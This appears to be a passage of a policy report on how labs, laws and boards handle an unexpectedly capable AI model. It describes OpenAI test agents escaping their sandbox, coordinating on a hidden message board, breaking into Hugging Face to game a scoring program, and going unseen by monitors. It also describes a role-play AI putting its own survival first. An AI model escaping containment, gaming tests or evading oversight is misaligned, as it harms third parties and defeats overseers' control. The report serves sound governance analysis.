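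METR estimated in October that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, which is very close to the research threshold. In November the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The timing would be consistent with Anthropic reaching the research threshold, but it doesn't show that METR's estimate was the reason for the activation.

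Anthropic has acknowledged that a model's capabilities could surprise it. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the review that models go through before internal deployment, and lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limits of its safety argument.

### The clauses written for surprises

Earlier documents covered emergencies in more detail. The first draft of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023) included a fast track for severe risks that developed quickly. Staff could ask the Safety Advisory Group to deal with such a risk urgently, and the group's chair would arrange an immediate response with the company's leaders. The draft also called for safety drills at least once a year so that staff could practise default responses.

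The 2025 version keeps the fast track. It gets the right people into a meeting, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require a pause in work on the model while they talk. In the test case, engineers could keep training the model until the group had met and the chief executive had decided.

Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer to prevent surprises. Its tests were meant to give a warning early enough that even a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms) would not take a model to a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. It also admitted that one set of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving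 fairly smoothly, but that assumption would not hold in an unexpected jump.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the policy was rewritten, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed protections that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were equally strong but quicker to set up, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the missing protections were against theft, delete its weights. It would also compare any model in pretraining with the one that had triggered the stronger security standard, and pause training if the new model was as capable and the security was not in place.

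These rules would have determined much of the lab's response in the test case. Staff would have paused the run, moved the saved copy to a safer network and told the board and the trust. Version 3.4 contains none of these rules. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. That is a fair point about safeguards for unfamiliar abilities, but a weaker reason to drop a temporary pause, which is most useful when nobody yet knows what the right safeguards are. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best, but it is not obliged to.

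The oldest promise concerns a jump in capability at another lab. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building such AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding in the next two years.

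OpenAI never turned its Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival into a procedure. The Charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival qualifies, and OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case. OpenAI and Anthropic could each believe they were the safety-conscious project that the other should help. The promise would not apply if OpenAI itself trained the unexpected model, and its competitors have made no similar promise.

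### Laws that cover a model nobody has released

Safety laws mostly regulate products, so many of their duties begin when a company offers a model to customers. A few laws apply earlier. The most important in the United States is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

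These companies must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and follow it. They must also send summaries of any assessments they make of those risks to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has similar requirements but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Rule | Duty that can apply before release | Deadline | Largest penalty |
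|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow the published framework | Continuous | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Report a safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
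| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission of a model trained with over 10^25 operations | Two weeks after it passes that amount, or after the company knows it will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own, but the AI Act's fines can follow |

A surprising test score is not an incident under SB 53. Incidents are events such as injury from stolen weights, injury from a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In the test case, the company might therefore report the model to California only in its next quarterly summary, and only if it had assessed the risk of using the model internally.

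The duty to follow a published framework has more force because it could make OpenAI's promise to halt development legally binding, depending on which document contains the promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and described parts of its older framework as going beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps its compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy. A company could therefore have a strict voluntary policy and a looser one that a court could enforce.

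Supporters of SB 53 consider its demands modest because it is flexible. Fortune quoted one as saying that companies may choose their own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies, with revenue of $500 million, and an even smaller share for the largest labs. The European maximum for a company with $500 million in revenue would be about 15 times as high, and it grows with revenue.

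The EU requires labs to notify the Commission about a model based on the computation used to train it, so officials learn that a large model is coming but not whether it is stronger than planned. The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, requires more. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must evaluate models at chosen points during development and may continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. In the test case, that estimate would have been badly wrong, and the company would have to explain why it still considered the risks acceptable.

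In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

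The accord might still help if it gets outsiders into the labs. Amodei sees it as supporting embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator inside the lab could learn about an unexpectedly capable model within days instead of waiting for a quarterly summary.

### The dispute over testing inside a lab

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the legal arguments about internal testing now concern that incident. OpenAI had turned off its safety monitors and reduced the models' refusals to measure their full capabilities. Dillingham argues in *Control Failure* that almost no law is designed to cover internal testing, when a lab has its most capable models and the fewest restrictions on them. A rule requiring approval before release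 would not have applied to this test.

The incident also fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to protect, throughout development, against models that defeat the lab's own security. These changes would cover another escape of the same kind, but not the test case, because the model there has done nothing wrong.

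California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore used older and broader laws to sue OpenAI on November 16, accusing the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices in question. The complaint alleges that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

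The nuisance claim could affect internal testing more than the deception claim. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If a court agrees that developing a model this way can be a nuisance, a lab could be liable for a dangerous experiment even if it never sold the model. The deception claim depends on what the company promised, so it gives the public a way to hold a lab to its promises but could also lead labs to promise less.

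OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major lab had identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. A lab has to test a model without some of its safeguards to learn what it can do, so a court that punished all such tests could leave labs knowing less about their models. But a lab can remove a model's refusals without turning off the monitors that watch what it does, so a narrower ruling could still allow most testing.

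Other states are also investigating. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August over what it called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards. A coalition of 15 states has demanded explanations. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition complains that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but Dillingham describes the model as not yet released. Many legal duties depend on whether a model has been "released", a term that does not fit an escaped model well.

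The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think this exemption applies when a model escapes during internal testing. However, under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run, and the code of practice lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days.

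That clock starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. KQED reported that Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. If it does, it will have to take a position on how far the exemption goes.

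Dillingham thinks new legislation should require continuous monitoring. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would license independent auditors and give them access to labs' internal work, but it would require audits only twice a year. If a jump in capability happened just after one audit, the next could be almost six months away. Continuous monitoring would catch the jump much sooner, but it would give more outsiders access to secrets that thieves and rivals want.

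### Emergency plans from outside the labs

Researchers have proposed plans that go beyond what companies and governments have adopted. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid particular uses or shut the model down. The plan starts with preparation and monitoring, because a company that has never practised a shutdown may hesitate to carry one out when customers depend on the product.

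A shutdown would be much less disruptive in the test case because no customers would lose access. The lab could still prepare by appointing a team with the authority to restrict internal access.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with what happens inside a lab. It proposes four safeguards for when AI agents do much of the work of developing AI. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They should also quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities, and secure their software against theft by outsiders and insiders. The duty to tell the government would fill the largest gap in the test case, because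 it would apply even if the lab had not released the system and no accident had occurred.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. Escalation is the weak point because developers and governments haven't agreed on what should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who sees an unexpectedly high score therefore doesn't know whether to call a manager or the government, and an official who gets the call doesn't know what powers to use.

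A lab could set a trigger that doesn't require proof that the model is dangerous. For instance, it could freeze internal use for three days and call a named official whenever two independent tests put a model more than a year ahead of the lab's written forecast. Even with four false alarms a year, the lab would lose only 12 days of internal use of its newest model, or about 3% of the year. The estimates signatories make under the EU code could supply part of the forecast, but the code has no emergency procedure for a model that arrives long before its estimated date.

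## What exercises, interviews and a boardroom crisis show about decisions

Emergency rules work only if somebody at the lab applies them, perhaps within hours and while colleagues object. In May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who was then leading post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a product. In the interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked what OpenAI's plan was if it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or so.

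Schulman said that if AGI came much sooner than expected, OpenAI might slow down training and deployment a little until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. That could mean not training an even smarter version, isolating the model properly, or limiting the scale of its release. Patel then raised the possibility that other companies would catch up while OpenAI waited. Schulman said the large developers would probably have to agree on limits, since otherwise each would try to stay ahead and might compromise safety. He thought an agreement was possible because so few organisations could train the largest models, but he wasn't sure how to maintain it for long. When Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for, Schulman had no good answer.

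Critics complained, fairly, that Schulman attached a "maybe" to almost every measure and seemed to be guessing from experience instead of describing anything OpenAI had prepared. He didn't mention the fast track or the yearly drills in the draft framework that OpenAI had published five months earlier. But even a reviewer who found his answers far too relaxed admitted they had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving early at several companies at once.

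Schulman was more specific about detection. He said a lab should run many tests during training, for misbehaviour and for sudden jumps in ability. Before release, it should try the model in simulated conditions that are more likely to make it fail than real use. Schulman hoped to avoid the problem through frequent releases, each a little better than the last, because holding models back would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". A lab that has just had an unexpected jump can no longer move in small steps, since its next release will be a large one whenever it comes.

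### What happens when people play the decision-makers

In role-play exercises, groups face the same problem. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and became a more structured tabletop game a year later. Players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The facilitators ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, over nearly four years from September 2020. Races between the teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements and then struggled to enforce them. Hacking strongly affected who had the best AI, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

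The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027* and has since based others on the scenario. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes taking part in one with about a dozen players in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing everybody who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and a facilitator from the project made AI improve at the scenario's pace. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to set its goals. The resulting AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

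Another player compared two sessions of the exercise. In one, a capable and very worried US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the capable and worried government while the remaining players behaved as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed part of the difference to China's weaker leverage. These were only two sessions, and the dice rolls may have differed, but they suggest that a worried government helps only if it can stop the leading labs.

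RAND, an American research organisation, has concentrated on government. Its centre for AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and others, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. The centre has reported on some of them in detail. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, and a companion report with the same main title (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of another, Robot Insurgency.

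Fifty people took part in those four runs. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. They played the most senior members of the National Security Council, with the facilitator as national security adviser. Each run took two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

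In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to deter China and cooperate with it at the same time, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also doubted that the government could shut down systems on a large scale or analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Many players noted that the people with the necessary skills worked at private AI companies.

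Nobody in the RAND scenario played a lab, although a lab could have settled the players' main disagreement. If the agents had come from a company that knew its new model was far stronger than expected, a call from the company on the first day might have prevented a week of suspicion towards China. But the company would have to know that its own model was responsible, and OpenAI did not realise this at first in the Hugging Face case.

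### How far play predicts conduct

There is some evidence that role-play predicts decisions better than asking people what would happen. In experiments that the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published in 2002, volunteers acted out six real conflicts without knowing the outcomes. Their role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, while people who only read descriptions of the conflicts and guessed were right 28% of the time. One likely reason is that a role-player has to respond to what the other side does, which is hard to imagine alone.

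That result probably carries over only in part. Green's conflicts had already happened, so the researchers could write realistic roles and knew the possible outcomes. AI exercises depend on their designers' assumptions about what an advanced model can do and how quickly it improves. In Adler's session the facilitator announced the AI's abilities, so the players never had to ask whether a surprising score came from a bug. A real lab would have to settle that first, which might take a week.

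Players also have little to lose. Somebody playing a chief executive can freeze a model without angering investors or losing colleagues to a rival. A player may also be too reckless, since nobody will die if the AI escapes in the game. The errors could go in either direction, so one can't correct for them by assuming that real executives would be a bit less cautious.

The exercises are more useful for finding missing preparations. RAND's players discovered that they had no list of the systems they would want to unplug first, and that finding doesn't depend on whether they behaved exactly like a real cabinet. A lab could learn similar things by running a drill with its own chief executive, directors and security staff to check whether they could reach one another at night, who had the power to cut off access to the weights, and how long cutting it off took.

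### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known real test of who controls a lab came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could replace the chief executive without asking investors. The board had six members: Altman; the company's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

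| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What they did | What gave them leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | The board | Dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair; Brockman resigned | Legal control of the company |
| November 18–19 | Investors and executives | Pressed for Altman's return; talks failed, and the board chose an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive | Future funding and day-to-day management |
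| Monday, November 20 | Microsoft | Announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman | Money, computing power and rights to OpenAI's technology |
| Monday, November 20 | Employees | More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow them | Skills that OpenAI couldn't replace |
| Tuesday, November 21 | The board | Agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board | Only its formal consent was still needed |

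Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, so it had no formal say in the dismissal and learned of it only shortly before the public did. But it could offer OpenAI's staff somewhere to continue the same work, with the same technology and plenty of chips, which made their threat to leave believable. Many of them also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

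The directors had too little information and shared too little of it. Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. In sworn testimony that became public in 2025, Sutskever described compiling a 52-page memo about Altman, largely from material supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The outside directors therefore depended on two executives for much of their case. They kept their plans secret from Altman's allies and gave the staff few reasons afterwards, so most employees had to take sides without seeing the evidence. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which left the board without the insiders who had informed it.

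The crisis is an imperfect guide to an unexpected capability jump, because it was a dispute about a person. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff would find a pause in work on one model much easier to accept than the loss of their chief executive, and many might support it. A board that could show them an alarming test result would also have a better argument than one that offered only a short statement about candour.

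The comparison with OpenAI's boardroom crisis becomes closer if the chief executive refuses to pause. The board's last resort is then to dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's employees and largest investor reversed such a decision within five days. A board that wants real power over an unexpectedly strong model would need to learn about it from someone other than the chief executive, and to win over the people who run the computers before a confrontation.

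### Who controls the labs now

Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

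The foundation's legal power looks much like the old board's. The main addition is the safety committee that California's attorney general insisted on. But at the time of the reorganisation, the foundation's and the company's boards had nearly the same members. If the company's board wanted to keep using a risky model internally, the foundation's directors would mostly have to overrule themselves to stop it. Microsoft's position has weakened somewhat, since OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers and has far more employees than one company could easily absorb in a weekend.

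Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees own no shares, so they wouldn't lose money by supporting a pause. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, however, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That clause, which no public dispute has tested, protects investors if the trust goes badly wrong, but it also means the trustees could lose authority if they alienate too many shareholders at once.

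By November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market. A listing brings in shareholders who may know little about AI safety, and the share price would show directors the cost of a pause within minutes. It also restricts what executives can say, because shareholders could sue them for misleading the market if they told investors that development was on schedule while the newest model was frozen on an isolated network. That risk could push a lab to disclose a capability jump earlier than it otherwise would, or to avoid writing down how alarmed it is. But Anthropic postponed a training run that same month, so a coming listing doesn't rule out delay.

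### Rivals and revenue

Fear of rivals is the reason labs give most often for not slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but says no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma between two labs, each does better by racing if the other pauses, and does worst if it pauses while the other races. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both race even though each would prefer that both pause.

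An unexpected jump can temporarily change those payoffs. For instance, a lab that made about seventeen months of expected progress in six would be about eleven months ahead of rivals that had stayed on the old trend. It could spend two months studying the model and still lead by nine. Pressure from rivals should therefore be weakest just after a large jump, which is also when the lab knows least about the model and a pause is most useful.

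The lab's managers might conclude that they have a few weeks to use their advantage. Nobody at the lab could prove them wrong, because they can't see what rivals have trained but not released. The jump in capability may have come from an idea that several labs are trying, and the lab's own researchers could spread it when they talk to people elsewhere or change jobs.

Revenue should matter less in the first weeks, because a lab can freeze its newest model and keep selling the old ones. Suppose it earns $1 billion a week and expects the new model to raise sales by a fifth. Each week of delay then costs it $200 million in potential sales, while the existing $1 billion keeps coming in. The lab can also serve customers with chips it would have used for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve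 outside customers, so that they could keep earning while research slowed.

The pressure would grow if the pause lasted. A rival's release could take customers away, and lenders who financed data centres on the assumption of rapid growth would ask questions. But executives who say in the first week that the company must keep going are more likely to be talking about rivals than about this month's sales.

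### Staff who sign, stay or resign

Employees have the most immediate power. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used it to make the board bring back the company's chief executive. In 2026, many AI lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

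The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Schulman and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Schulman was by then chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines, and had told Patel two years earlier that developers would need to coordinate. thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. An early copy of the list, saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures. Nearly a quarter of them (267) are anonymous, even though the signatories' own bosses were signing. Some of these people may simply have wanted privacy, but others may have feared that being named would hurt their careers.

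The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) includes a common objection that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The signatories have a reasonable reply when the concern is the pace of the whole industry, since one lab's restraint wouldn't bind the rest. The objection is stronger when the concern is one unexpectedly capable model. The chief executive of the lab that trained it can freeze it the same day without an international agreement, and some of the signatories have that power or something close to it.

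Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 with a series of posts accusing both labs of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that senior researchers and executives choose milder words for the press than they use in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and said the company was trying its best.

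Coxon gave up a lot of money to speak freely. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of the Anthropic shares promised as pay would have vested, or become Coxon's to keep. Most people would wait, so if a capability jump happened shortly before an employee's shares vested, that person might keep quiet during the weeks when a warning could affect the decision. OpenAI once made this problem worse with exit agreements that threatened former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms in 2024 after they became public.

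The announcement of Coxon's resignation drew over 115 million views within about a day, so one employee can get the public's attention. Whether one employee can stop a project is much less clear. Coxon warned about the whole race, and Anthropic could answer in general terms. A lab would find it harder to dismiss a resignation over a particular model, but rivals and thieves would also learn from it that the model existed. An employee who wanted to stop the lab from using the model might achieve more by getting fifty colleagues to refuse to work on it, but in a tightly contained project perhaps only a few dozen people would know about it.

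### What a government could do in the first days

Governments could in principle overrule everyone else, but they would probably get involved late. RAND's players thought the government would need the labs' help just to understand an AI model. Political pressure so far has mostly consisted of appeals. On September 4, 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws issued a letter calling on all frontier labs to establish an agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety before it was too late.

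Officials might also push a lab to go faster. Critics of the staff petition asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, and a security agency that learned of a uniquely capable American model might ask the same question. The agency could want the model for defence, or want to keep it from everyone else. A lab that asks the government to help contain the model would give up some control over what happens next, and its executives would know that when deciding whether to ask.

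The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order a temporary pause with almost no preparation, although preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. For the labs, it suggests contingency plans for specific events, including a training run that "ends up more capable than expected", and internal rules to ensure managers follow them. One person would be responsible for responding to signs of misalignment and could withdraw a model from internal use. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) cites a Guidelight AI Standards study that found few top labs have published even a plan for shutting down a model that resists control. The person responsible for withdrawing a model would need the practical means to cut off access to its weights, and enough support among the staff that nobody switched it back on.

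## What labs did when their models surprised them

Labs have withheld and withdrawn models before, but none of those models is known to have far exceeded its forecast. Some of the surprises involved a model's capabilities, and others involved actions it took without permission.

### Two models kept from the public

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of web pages, but it could also write fairly convincing news stories, and translate and summarise a little. OpenAI's researchers noticed this before anyone else had used the model. They worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

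OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 kept a model of that size from the public for about six months, until two computer science graduates published one in August. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Waiting did OpenAI little harm because it had no product to sell, although some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. GPT-2 was also weak enough that OpenAI could reasonably release part of it and see what people did, which would not be a safe way to learn about a far stronger model.

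In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model specifically to find them, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations and some 40 smaller groups so they could fix flaws before criminals had a similar tool, and offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

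Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since late February. The company had allowed 24 hours to check that version for misalignment before wide internal use, its first review of this kind. Outsiders learned of the model in late March, when journalists found a draft announcement in a data store Anthropic had left open. In June, Anthropic released a safer version to the public. One of its product heads called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

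The public waited about two months after the announcement, while Anthropic's staff waited a day. Giving staff access first makes sense if the main danger is customers misusing the model. It protects much less against theft or misalignment, since both can cause harm while only employees have access.

Outsiders can't tell how much Mythos surprised Anthropic without seeing what the company forecast before training. METR's graph, as redrawn by dprkay, suggests a substantial jump. But Anthropic already had tests for hacking, staff who understood the results, and partners willing to fix the flaws.

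### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model the company had trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and started monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

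The next day, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident, in which several of its models left their test environment and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face's. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

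OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and expected to see some, but it did not expect agents working on separate tasks to find one another and cooperate. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

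METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the test's answers without solving the problems, and were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could make it look as if they had solved them properly. Early accounts had assumed that the agents were after the answers. OpenAI later established that its own version of the program did not check whether the problems had been solved properly, so the attack did not help the agents even with this aim.

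The hardest tasks seem to have prompted much of this behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses a message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
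| July 5 | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused, repairs the system and later resumes testing | The security team, which doesn't understand the board's significance |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data | Still nobody at OpenAI |
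| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity | OpenAI's security team |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI, which notifies Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI takes responsibility publicly | Everyone |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the alert that exposed the attack. One team saw the early signs, but only a different team could act on them. A lab could have the same problem after a capability jump, for instance if the people running one test saw an unexpectedly high score but the security team never heard about it.

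OpenAI already had programs that monitored models' written reasoning and could have caught the attack. They covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal programming work, but not these tests. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a separate check, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use.

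OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, the day of the alert, before it had connected its agents to the attack. It disclosed its role two days later. In updates to that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it. A board committee oversaw the review. OpenAI also imposed strict controls on its research systems and accepted that these controls would slow research.

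When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on it, the best American models' safeguards got in the way. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue". Common Dreams reported that Khlaaf blamed faulty rewards on a task OpenAI had assigned, and thought few people understood the known limits of sandboxes. Amodei accepted in September that the economic damage was minimal, but worried that a similar swarm with more ability and the same aims could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. These views are compatible, because bad rewards and a leaky sandbox did little damage with this model but could do far more with a much stronger one.

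### Astra

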